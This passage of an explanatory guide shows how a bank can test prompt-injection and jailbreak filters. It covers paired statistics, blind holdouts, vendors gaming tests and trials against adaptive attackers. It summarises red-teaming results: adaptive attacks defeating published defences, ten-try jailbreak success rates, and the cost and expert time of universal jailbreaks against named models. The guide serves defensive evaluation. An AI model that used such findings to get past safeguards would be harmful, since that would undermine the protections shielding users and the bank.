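The products agree on 330 attacks, which give no information about which is better. If the two were equally good, the other 70 should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. They split 45 to 25. McNemar's test measures how surprising that is:

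z = (45 − 25) ÷ √(45 + 25) = 2.39

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, meaning two equally good products would differ by at least this much about 2% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

If the bank had only the two totals, it would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of attacks. The p-value would then be about 0.06, and the bank would find no significant difference. The 95% interval for A's lead is 0.9 to 9.1 points with the paired results, but −0.3 to 10.3 points without them. Some attacks are harder than others for every product, and comparing the products on the same attacks cancels out much of that variation. The bank should save each product's verdict on every case so that it can make this comparison. It should compare false alarms the same way, since A might have caught more attacks just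 by flagging more of everything.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares several versions of McNemar's test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact version, which textbooks traditionally recommend for small samples, was too cautious. In a study of 161 cancer patients before and after a treatment, it gave a p-value of 0.053, compared with 0.033 for the formula above. The paper recommends a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its error rate never exceeded the intended 5% in these scenarios, and it gave a p-value of 0.035 for the cancer study. For Products A and B, it gives 0.017.

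The number of attacks needed for a paired comparison depends on the size of the gap and how often the products disagree. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that, for results that are either caught or missed, comes to

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

Here d is the share of attacks on which the products disagree, and g is the gap in catch rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. With 17.5% disagreement and a 5-point gap, as in the example, the bank needs about 540 attacks. With 400, it had about a two in three chance of detecting the gap it found. If it tested each product on a separate set, it would need about 900 attacks per product. Detecting a 10-point gap with the same disagreement would take only about 130 shared attacks.

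Kotawala found a similar advantage on a public leaderboard of language models, where paired tests reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns of an easy mistake with popular sample-size calculators. Some give the number of cases for each of two separate groups, and people may reduce that number to allow for pairing without realising that it covers only one group's variation. In Kotawala's example, this mistake gives 515 cases instead of the correct 1,028.

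In one example, Miller calculates that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap. The correct figure is about 727, because the paper's assumptions imply a variance of 1/12 and the calculation mistakenly uses 1/9. Either way, few buyers will have enough attacks to separate products that differ by 3 points, and they may do better to choose between such products on false alarms or price.

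### Attacks written from templates

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the bank's 400 attacks come from 40 templates, each with ten variations in names, amounts and wording. A filter that catches one variation will probably catch most of the others. Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-cluster correlation, which is 0 if variations of a template are no more alike than other attacks and 1 if a product always catches all of them or none. For templates of equal size, the effective number of cases is

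n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where m is the number of variations per template and r is the correlation. If r is 0.5, the bank's 400 attacks carry as much information as 400 ÷ 5.5, or about 73 independent ones. A catch rate of 80% would then have an interval of about 69% to 88%, rather than 76% to 84%.

Writing more variations of each template hardly helps. With 20 per template, the bank would have 800 attacks but an effective number of only 76, and no number of variations could raise that above 80. If the bank instead wrote 80 templates with five variations each, the same total of 400 attacks would be worth about 133 independent ones. The contract study described earlier is an extreme case, because it placed the same nine attack passages in each of 60 private contracts, producing 540 test cases with only nine wordings.

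Ignoring clusters can make a result look far more precise than it is. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) was three times the one calculated without clusters. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Kotawala looked at nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard of 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably, rising to six when the calculation accounted for similarities between questions on the same subject.

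The simplest correction is to calculate the catch rate for each template and treat the 40 rates as the data. To compare two products, the bank can do the same with the difference in their catch rates on each template. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same principle, resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. These methods are less reliable with few clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave accurate intervals on small sets.

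Harmless messages come in clusters too. If 2,000 of 3,000 tool outputs are copies of the same password confirmation, the bank can't apply the rule of three to all 3,000, because the filter will probably treat every copy alike. The bank has tested one common message and 1,000 others.

### Running each case more than once

Many filters give the same text the same score every time, so repeating a test adds no information. But an assistant built on a language model may act on a malicious invoice in one run and ignore it in the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware and the test environment as sources of variation besides the model's randomness.

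Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that comes from the choice of questions from the noise in a model's answers to each one. Repeated runs average out only the second kind:

variance of the score = (variance between cases + variance between runs ÷ k) ÷ n

where k is the number of runs per case. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two runs per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

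For the bank, this means new invoices are usually more useful than repeated runs. Under Miller's assumption, running 100 invoices once each gives a standard error of 5 points. Running each of them four times reduces it to 3.5 points, while running 400 different invoices once each reduces it to 2.5. Repeated runs make more sense when good test cases are expensive to write. They can also help a lot in a paired comparison. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that the gap between two models typically has to be 11 points to be significant without pairing or repeated runs, but only 2 to 4 points with both.

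Runs of the same invoice form a cluster, so the bank must not count 100 invoices run four times as 400 cases. It should average the runs for each invoice and analyse the 100 averages. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), proposes a more elaborate option, a statistical model that estimates how difficult each case is and how much each source contributes to the variation in results.

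### Many products, and stopping early

A p-value of 0.02 is weaker evidence if it is the lowest from many comparisons. Eight products make 28 possible pairs. If all eight were equally good, as in the winner's-curse example, there would still be about a 50% chance that at least one pair showed a statistically significant difference.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 limit by the number of comparisons. Young compared ten guardrail models in 45 pairs, so used a limit of 0.0011. With three products, the limit would be 0.0167, and the p-value for the difference between Products A and B would be slightly above it. Holm's method is a little less strict. It tests the smallest p-value against 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest against 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping when a p-value is above its limit. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*,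 applied Holm's method to nine language models on a benchmark of 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, and the largest of those three was 1.3 points. Chandrahas had only the models' total scores and so could not run a paired test, which might have found more differences.

These corrections make real differences harder to find, so it helps to plan fewer comparisons. If the bank mainly wants to know whether any of seven new products beats its current one, it can correct for seven comparisons instead of 28. It should write down which comparisons it will make before seeing any results.

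Checking results as they come in also makes false positives more likely. Suppose the bank checks after every 80 of its 400 attacks and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05. Its chance of finding a difference between two equally good products rises from 5% to about 14%. Some methods let a tester stop at any time, but they require stronger evidence. In Kotawala's analysis, they roughly doubled the threshold a result had to clear.

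The bank can safely stop a test early to reject a product if it fixed the stopping rule beforehand. A product has to catch at least 334 of 400 attacks to show that its catch rate is above 80%, so the bank can stop at the 67th miss, when the product can no longer reach 334.

### What a small budget can still buy

A small test is much better at ruling out a bad product than at confirming a good one. If a product catches 11 or fewer of 20 varied attacks, the exact 95% confidence interval for its catch rate ends below 77%, so the bank can reject a rate of 80%. A product that really catches 80% of attacks would score this low only about 1% of the time. One that catches 50% would do so three times in four, and one that catches 30% would almost always do so.

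The bank needs to test about 1,500 harmless messages without a false alarm to support a false-alarm rate below 0.2%, but two false alarms in 100 randomly chosen harmless messages are enough to rule that rate out. A filter that flags 5% of harmless messages would produce at least two false alarms in a sample of 100 96% of the time.

A buyer with little money could therefore screen every product on 20 attacks and 100 harmless messages, then spend the rest of its budget on testing the two or three that pass. The second round should use new cases, since those products may have passed the first by luck. The screen shouldn't be much smaller. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics on fewer than 15 cases.

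Pairing can also save reviewers' time on live traffic. If two products both flag a message or both let it through, that message doesn't affect the difference between them, so nobody has to label it. Suppose Product A flags 600 messages and Product B flags 500, including 400 that A also flagged. Reviewers would normally read all 700 flagged messages, but they only need to read the 300 that just one product flagged to find out which product catches more attacks and which raises more false alarms.

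## How can the test be kept blind?

Many filters run on the vendor's servers, so the buyer has to send the vendor every test case. After the first run, the vendor has the whole holdout except the labels. Withholding the labels gives little protection, because an engineer who reads the cases can usually tell which ones are attacks.

The first score is still valid if nobody changes the product during the run, but a second score can be misleading. Suppose a filter catches 320 of the bank's 400 attacks, and the vendor then writes rules that stop half of the 80 it missed. The filter would score 90% on a retest, even if it still caught only 80% of new attacks. The vendor may not consider this cheating, since learning from customers' traffic can be part of the service.

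A slow run could affect even the first score, because someone could read the cases and respond before it ends. If the holdout has 400 attacks and 3,000 harmless messages, a filter as fast as Lakera Guard was in Palit and Woods's test would finish in about four minutes, too quickly for that. At Rebuff's 29 seconds per prompt, the run would take 27 hours. The bank should put the cases in random order, so that a jump in the catch rate between the first half and the second would suggest something had changed.

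### Ways to protect the cases

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| On-premises run | The vendor never receives the cases | The offline version may differ from the cloud service |
| No-retention terms | The vendor promises to delete the cases and not train on them | The buyer can't easily check |
| Single-use batches | Later tests use cases the vendor hasn't seen | The vendor still has each batch once the buyer has run it |
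| Fresh cases | Nobody could have configured a product for them | A new batch may be easier or harder than the last |
| Mixing tests into ordinary traffic | The vendor can't easily tell which messages are tests | The vendor still receives the text |

Running the product on the buyer's own machines, with no outside connection, gives the strongest protection. Some vendors don't offer this, and a product that normally relies on the vendor's cloud may perform worse offline. The bank can check for this by running both versions on the development set. If they give the same verdict on nearly every case, the offline version is a reasonable substitute. The bank should also keep the product's logs to itself, because they may contain the text of the cases.

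No-retention terms are worth having, but they rely on trust. A copy of the test data could survive in a log or at another company whose model the filter uses, so the contract has to cover both.

With single-use batches, the bank might split 800 attacks at random into two holdouts of 400 and save one for the renewal. Each estimate would be less precise, with a confidence interval about 7.8 points wide instead of 5.5 at a catch rate of 80%. The bank can add a used batch to the development set and also use it to check whether a vendor has learned from it. If a filter's catch rate on the old batch rises from 80% to 95% but it catches only 80% of the new one, the vendor has probably fitted the product to the old cases.

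Writing fresh cases after vendors have finished configuring their products also rules out earlier leaks. But a product might score lower than last year only because the new attacks are harder. To check, the bank can keep a free detector on its own machines, never update it, and run it on every batch. If the product's catch rate falls by ten points and the detector's does too, the new batch is probably harder.

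Mixing tests into ordinary traffic works for a product that the bank already uses or is piloting. Among 100,000 real messages, 400 planted attacks would make up only 0.4% of the traffic. The vendor can use the filter's alerts to find the attacks it caught, but the missed attacks, which would help the vendor most, will look like any other message. The planted attacks must point to dummy accounts so that a miss doesn't cost anyone money.

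For a cloud product, the bank would probably combine several of these methods. It could send a recently written batch once, under no-retention terms, and keep a second batch that it never sends to anyone.

### Products altered for a test

Keeping the test cases secret doesn't help if the vendor submits a different product from the one it sells. In 2015 three antivirus testing labs, AV-Comparatives, AV-Test and Virus Bulletin, withdrew that year's certifications from the Chinese company Qihoo 360. According to their joint statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, all the products Qihoo had submitted used Bitdefender's detection engine and had Qihoo's own engine switched off. As far as the labs could tell, customers in Qihoo's main markets got the opposite settings, which offered considerably less protection and probably more false alarms. Qihoo had also directed the product's cloud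 lookups to servers nearer the labs.

The labs called this cheating, The Register reported in *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015). Qihoo denied giving them a different version and said it would stop taking part in their tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*.

Downloading the product independently might not have exposed the difference, because the labs found the test settings even in versions on seemingly public parts of Qihoo's website. But submitting a special version isn't always cheating. Qihoo accused two rivals, Baidu and Tencent, of submitting special versions. The labs confirmed that those products differed from the public ones but found that the differences gave no advantage.

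AV-Test also discovered that a company other than Qihoo had improved its speed scores by making its product skip files and processes with certain names. Within a week of the Qihoo announcement, the labs censured Tencent for gaming speed tests, according to Graham Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*. They said Tencent's changes could make its product worse at detecting real threats.

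In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. Researchers had noticed that emissions were higher on the road by measuring exhaust there.

Neither scandal involved AI guardrails, but a cloud vendor could easily recognise a test. The bank's holdout would arrive in one burst from a new account, and 12% of the messages would be attacks. The bank can make the test less obvious by using an ordinary customer account. After buying, it can also hide 100 unused attacks in live traffic, as the equivalent of a road test. If the product caught 85% of the 400 attacks in the original test but only 70% of the hidden ones, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, provided the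 bank had drawn both sets from the same pool.

### Face recognition and antibody tests

NIST has tested face recognition software for years without giving developers the test images. One of its studies covered nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers and used more than 18 million images, according to NIST. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) requires developers to send compiled software, which NIST runs on its own machines. The software may not send data to outside resources or read data from them. It may not require NIST to switch between modes, and it must give the same output for the same input, whatever it has processed before. NIST checks this last rule. If it catches a developer breaking that rule or the ban on outside communication, it can stop evaluating all of that developer's software and publish the reason.

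Developers also can't hide a bad result. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) lets them withdraw without a public record only until NIST receives their software. After that, NIST publishes the results under their names. A buyer could similarly record every product that enters its test, including any that the vendor withdraws after seeing a score.

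In July 2026 NIST announced a similar programme for AI models. Organisations can supply a dataset that nobody else can access and have leading models tested on it. The first three tasks involve image analysis, so the programme doesn't yet help someone buying a filter.

US health agencies ran a blinded test of kits that detect antibodies to the COVID-19 virus in blood, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published the results. The agencies tested each kit on 110 frozen blood samples, 30 with antibodies and 80 without. FDA's *Serology Test Evaluation Report* (2020) on a kit from Jiangsu Superbio describes how the operator practised on known samples, followed the manufacturer's instructions, and then tested the panel in random order without knowing what any sample was or what result to expect. The kit detected all 30 positive samples but also gave a positive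 result for 13 of the 80 negative ones. The FDA calculated that if 5% of the people tested had antibodies, only about a quarter of the kit's positive results would be correct.

Because the panel was small, even a score of 30 out of 30 gave a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate that went down to 88.7%. The FDA also published results for one lot of an Advaite kit, which detected 26 of 30 positive samples on one panel and 28 of 30 on another. Buyers who use small single-use batches should expect differences of this size even when a product hasn't changed. The FDA also warned that the samples were not chosen at random, so the results might not match performance in real use.

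Antibody kits are much easier to test blind than cloud filters, because a kit can't send anything back to its manufacturer. The FDA even published the Superbio kit's result for each of the 110 samples. Knowing that a kit got sample D0047 wrong doesn't give the manufacturer any of the blood, but anyone who has read a text test case can fit a product to it.

### Help before the freeze

Vendors who object to a test run without their help can point to specific mistakes. Lakera's evaluation guide advises buyers to test with a recommended or suitable custom policy "rather than the default strictest policy". It also says the most common cause of false alarms is passing the developer's instructions to the filter as if a user had written them. Wrong labels caused similar trouble for Sheltron in Liu's tests.

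The antivirus labs, by contrast, usually insist on default settings, because most people never change them. The two positions are compatible, because a test should use the settings the buyer will run. If the bank's staff would adjust the filter with Lakera's help, the bank should test the adjusted version. A small company that would leave the settings alone should test the defaults.

The bank can therefore give vendors as much help as they want until it freezes the configuration, and none afterwards. Lakera's guide recommends adjusting the settings after measuring how the product performs on representative data, and again while connecting it to the buyer's applications. Both adjustments should be finished before the freeze. The guide says tests on a fixed set of cases can take less than a week, so two weeks for configuration should usually be enough. It also says a successful evaluation typically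 finds a false alarm rate of about 0.1% on the buyer's production data. To check a rate that low, the bank needs thousands of harmless messages, which it has to collect before the vendor's engineers arrive.

A practice run can catch faulty installations early. For a face recognition challenge, NIST (2017) gave developers a package of sample images and required them to run their software on it before submitting. Their outputs had to match those from NIST's own run. The bank can do the same with some development cases. If the vendor's engineers and the bank's staff get different verdicts from the same product, they should find out why before anyone uses the holdout.

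### The procedure

1. The bank gives every vendor the same development set and the same two weeks to configure its product. Someone outside the buying team keeps the holdout. That person can also give vendors a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered a case. Vendors can't work out the cases from the hash, but an auditor can later use it to confirm that the bank didn't swap any.

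2. The bank freezes each configuration. The vendor confirms the version, policy and threshold in writing, and the bank removes the vendor's access to the settings. The threshold has to be part of the freeze. Goehausen and Sousa matched their detector's false-alarm rates to competitors' by choosing thresholds on the same cases they then scored. They acknowledge that this "double-dipping" slightly overstates the results.

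3. The bank writes its analysis plan and lodges a dated copy with someone who has no stake in the result, such as an internal auditor. The plan states the pass mark, the false-alarm limit, the comparisons the bank will make and how it will count timeouts. It should also say what happens if a product exceeds the false-alarm limit on the holdout after meeting it on the development set. The bank might reject the product, or allow a small margin for chance.

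4. The bank runs the holdout once through every product, on the same day if possible. It runs 200 development cases just before and just after. If a filter that normally gives the same text the same score suddenly gives different ones, the vendor has probably changed something. The bank may repeat a case only for a technical failure that the plan defined in advance. The antibody lab did this when it repeated two tests because the kit's built-in control had failed, which had nothing to do with whether the answer was right.

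5. Someone who won't do any grading removes product names from the outputs, gives each output its own random code and shuffles them all together. Labelling them "Product A" and "Product B" at this stage would be riskier, because a grader who recognised the style of one output would then know who had made all the others.

6. The graders score the coded outputs. Afterwards, the bank asks them to guess which product each one came from. With 60 outputs split evenly among three products, guessing blindly would give about 20 correct answers. If a grader gets 30 right, the blinding has probably failed, and the bank should have someone else regrade the doubtful cases.

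7. The bank groups the scores by product, still without names. The committee applies the plan, writes down its ranking and only then learns which product is which.

If a script does the grading, the other steps still apply. Vendors will want to know what their products missed. After the decision, the bank can tell them how many attacks of each type their products missed. If it shows them the actual cases, it should move those cases to the development set.

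### How repeated scores leak the holdout

A losing vendor will often ask for another try. Even if the vendor has never seen the cases, it learns something about them from each score it receives. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large this effect can be in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated random data with 10,000 attributes per case and assigned the labels at random, so any classifier's true accuracy would be 50%. A simulated analyst then chose 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the holdout data reserved for testing. A classifier built from those attributes appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets.

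A method called the reusable holdout limits what each answer reveals. In the bank's case, a program would compare a product's score on the development set with its score on the holdout. If the two were close, the vendor would learn only that the development score was about right. If they were far apart, the vendor would get the holdout score with some random noise added. The bank would limit the number of these noisy scores, and once the vendor reached the limit, it would get no more answers of either kind.

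The method can handle a very large number of questions if few of them use up the budget, but its mathematical guarantee requires far more data than a buyer will have. By the paper's formula, a buyer would need about four million cases to keep ten answers within five points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment, which still prevented the false 63%. They say the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use.

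*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method for machine-learning competitions, where entrants have the test cases but not the labels, as a cloud vendor does after a first run. The paper also describes how an entrant could climb the rankings without learning anything useful. The entrant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50% and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, 1,000 such submissions would produce an apparent accuracy of about 61%. With 400 labels, 100 submissions would produce the same result.

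The Ladder gives an entrant a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the entrant can't learn from small random differences. The error grows far more slowly than with ordinary scoring, where 100 times as many submissions can make it ten times as large. An entrant with several accounts can weaken this protection, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The bank should therefore count attempts by a vendor and its resellers together.

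Ordinary competitors may do much less damage than these examples suggest. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from a real competition with 200 teams and found little overfitting. The leading entries did slightly better on the private cases than on the cases for which teams had been receiving scores. A vendor that keeps the cases is probably a bigger danger to the bank than one that only learns a few scores.

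### How many looks to allow

If the cases have gone to a vendor's servers, the bank should test that vendor only once on each batch. It should use new cases for any retest, even if the vendor has agreed to delete the old ones.

If the cases have stayed on the bank's machines, the bank can allow a few more attempts, as long as it tells the vendor only "pass" or "not yet" and stops at the first pass. A vendor told only "not yet" learns so little that it could have chosen its next version beforehand. Three attempts are then no worse than testing three versions chosen in advance, so the bank can apply the Bonferroni correction for three comparisons. To show a catch rate above 80%, a product would have to catch 338 of the 400 attacks instead of 334, or 339 if the bank allows five attempts.

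Revealing exact scores would require a much higher pass mark. A score on 400 attacks can take 401 different values, so two scores have about 161,000 possible combinations, and the vendor could respond differently to each. To give the same guarantee on the third attempt, the bank would have to raise the pass mark to 358. Few vendors could exploit this worst case, but the bank can avoid the problem by saying only "not yet".

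The bank should write the maximum number of attempts into its analysis plan, and three is probably enough. Each new version has to go through the freeze again. Once the bank has told a vendor its exact score or shown it any case its product missed, the bank should stop using that batch to test the vendor's products.

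## How should the test treat attackers who adapt?

A catch rate on a fixed set of attacks estimates how well a product would stop attackers who don't adapt to it. The people who wrote those attacks usually never saw the product, and they can't revise the ones it blocked. Real attackers can, so the buyer also needs a trial in which people or software attack each product and keep changing their attacks to get past it.

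OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much a static score depends on which system the attacks were written to beat. OpenAI tested several models on a fixed set of jailbreaks that automated attackers had written to defeat its past models. The older models refused fewer of them than Astra did, which OpenAI says it expected. A buyer creates the same distortion if it builds a holdout from attacks that got past its current filter. That filter will miss nearly all of them, while a new product may catch some just because it is different.

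*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers didn't measure how much effort each defence took to beat, and they caution that the results don't rank the defences.

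In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured the effect of allowing an attacker ten tries. They protected two small language models with simple defences. "Spotlighting" marks the user's text as data rather than instructions, and a "self-reminder" adds a note about the safety rules. Their layered defence combines both ideas and has the model check its own reply before releasing it. They sent one fixed prompt for each of 300 harmful requests, then let an AI attacker make up to ten attempts at each request.

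| Model | Defence | One fixed attack | Up to ten adaptive tries | Ten independent tries |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 98% |
| | Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 93% |
| | Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 90% |
| | Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 21.7% | 47.7% | 91% |
| | Self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 57% |
| | Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 52% |
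| | Layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 34% |

*Share of requests for which an attack succeeded, from Bayoumi and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the fixed-attack rate.*

On Llama, the static test showed no real difference between spotlighting and the self-reminder. A buyer who chose spotlighting for its slightly better score would have got the defence that failed about twice as often against a persistent attacker.

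Some of the rise may come from grading errors, because a classifier decided whether each attempt had succeeded. If it wrongly counted 1% of failures as successes, ten failed tries would produce at least one false success almost 10% of the time.

### The arithmetic of persistence

If an attacker has a chance p of getting past a filter on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

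1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker who has a 1% chance of success per try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Small differences between products can therefore matter a great deal. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts in one test of indirect prompt injection, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. Over 100 independent tries, those rates would give the attacker a 19% chance of at least one success against Astra and a 98% chance against the older model.

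Real tries aren't independent. Resending the same text to a filter that always gives it the same score achieves nothing. Some goals are also much harder than others. A 1% average success rate could mean that every try works for one goal in 100 and none work for the rest, so 100 tries at a typical goal would still fail. But attackers learn from their failures, which improves their chances. In the table above, the success rate over ten tries was always lower than it would be if tries were independent, sometimes by a factor of three. The bank has to measure how well a product resists persistent attackers, because it can't work that out from the static catch rate.

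### Setting up the trial

The bank should start by writing down who the attacker is. It might choose two:

| | Customer in the chat | Sender of an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Has an ordinary account and sees every reply | Can send documents and sees only whether money arrives |
| Knowledge | Knows the bank uses a filter, but not which one | Owns a copy of the same product |
| Time | One hour per goal | One hour per goal |
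| Tries | 100 messages | Unlimited practice, then five invoices |

The testers' level of access can change the result considerably. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, prototypes of its safeguards and model variants with some guardrails removed. AISI could also have individual protections switched off. Testers with that much help will probably find weaknesses faster than an outsider would. The bank's testers shouldn't see a filter's scores unless a real attacker could.

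The bank should then test each product with the same testers, hours, number of tries and attack software, and pay the same bonus for getting past any of them. It can't save money by developing attacks against one product and replaying them on the others. When Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and replayed each one once on Llama behind the same defence, only 7% worked.

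Testers improve with practice and get tired, so the order matters. With three products and an undefended control, four testers can use these orders:

| Tester | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | No product | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | No product |
| 3 | C | No product | B | A |
| 4 | No product | A | C | B |

Every product appears once in each position in the testing order and directly follows every other product exactly once. The bank should give testers new goals for each product and rotate the sets of goals too. It can also replace every product's blocking message with the same neutral one, so that testers don't recognise a vendor and give up early.

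As in the static test, the control is the same assistant without a filter. If testers need 30 minutes to misdirect a payment with a product and 28 minutes without one, the product adds very little protection. Bayoumi and colleagues also used their control to choose cases, and dropped two public benchmarks because the undefended models already refused almost everything in them.

For payments, the bank can judge success by checking whether money reached a dummy account. Written replies need blind grading, as before. FAR.AI, a research organisation, used both software and people to judge jailbreaks of leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. Reviewers who saw neither verdict rechecked the 84 cases where the software and the human labels disagreed,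 and overturned 18 of the human labels. The bank should have a person confirm every bypass and a second person check a sample of the failures.

### Bypasses against effort

Suppose each of the four testers pursues five goals against each product, for up to an hour per goal. That gives 20 attempts per product and takes at most 80 hours of work. The results might look like this:

| | Bypassed within 5 minutes | Within 20 minutes | Within 60 minutes |
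|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No product | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Product A | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Product B | 9 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Product C | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The median time to a bypass might be about 35 minutes for Product A and seven for Product B, but the final count after an hour would make them look almost equally weak.

The bank doesn't know Product C's time to bypass, only that each attempt would have taken more than 60 minutes. Statisticians call each of these results a censored observation. Recording these attempts as taking 60 minutes would be wrong, and leaving them out would be worse. If the bank left out unsuccessful attempts, a product that was bypassed once after ten minutes and withstood the other 19 attempts would have an average of ten minutes. It would look weaker than a product that was bypassed in all 20 attempts after an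 average of 30 minutes.

A survival curve correctly handles attempts that are interrupted before they succeed, by counting each one only until it stops. The curve starts at 100% and shows the share of attempts that have not yet succeeded at each point. At each bypass, the bank multiplies the current figure by the share of running attempts that did not succeed at that moment. If one of 20 attempts succeeds after four minutes, the curve drops to 95%. If an outage then ends another attempt after ten minutes, 18 are still running. If one of those succeeds after 12 minutes, the curve drops to 95% × 17/18, or about 90%. The bank can also draw a curve that uses the number of tries instead of minutes, which is more useful for automated attackers.

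Twenty attempts won't separate similar products. A standard comparison of two survival curves, the log-rank test, needs roughly

4 × 7.85 ÷ (ln h)²

bypasses in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, where h is how many times faster one product falls than the other. Detecting a twofold difference takes about 65 bypasses, and a fourfold one about 16. These figures assume independent attempts, but a tester who finds one method that works may use it on the next goal within a minute. The bank should therefore also report each tester's time to a first bypass, and treat a result from four testers as rough.

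Product C had no bypasses in 20 independent attempts, but under the rule for zero events described earlier, the chance of one within an hour could still be as high as 14%. If two products survive, the bank can extend the budget equally for both.

Timm and colleagues used censoring in a study that measured effort in dollars. They tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of publicly available techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an expert. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five dangerous fields. The random search found 63 for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at average costs of about $58 and $278 per jailbreak. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers reported the cost of a jailbreak for those models as more than $14,200.

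The researchers also made a stricter estimate that discounted near-duplicate jailbreaks and included the cost of confirming that an attack was reliable. Depending on the field, the cost was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search broke neither model. The order of the models stayed the same under the changed assumptions.

The $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost of searching with these static techniques. An attacker with a better method could spend much less. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a jailbreak has since gotten GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that survived, to help with cyberattacks.

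### What attacks have cost in practice

UK AISI measures how long its experts need to develop a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, and The Decoder reports a more recent result for GPT-5.5. The table lists these alongside the dollar costs and OpenAI's results for repeated prompt injection.

| System | Target | Effort | Result | Source |
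|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier leading system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes of expert time | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known weakness | UK AISI |
| System released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours of expert time | Universal jailbreak, newly developed | UK AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Malicious cyber requests | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak | The Decoder |
| Grok 4.5 | Five dangerous fields | About $58 per jailbreak | 63 universal jailbreaks | Timm and colleagues |
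| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Five dangerous fields | More than $14,200 | None found | Timm and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompt injection | 15 tries per scenario | 27.0% success | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Prompt injection | 15 tries per scenario | 8.5% success | OpenAI |

The 15-try results come from a collection of 1,810 existing attacks, so they measure repetition more than adaptation. That difference can matter a lot. On GPT-5.5, the 1,500 static combinations produced no universal jailbreak, but AISI's experts had developed one in six hours. OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI's test, so the two teams may have attacked different versions.

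These figures also depend heavily on the kind of harm the attacker is attempting. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about AISI's work, puts the time needed at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A vendor that quotes several hours for one kind of harm has therefore given the bank little evidence about how long it would take an attacker to misdirect payments.

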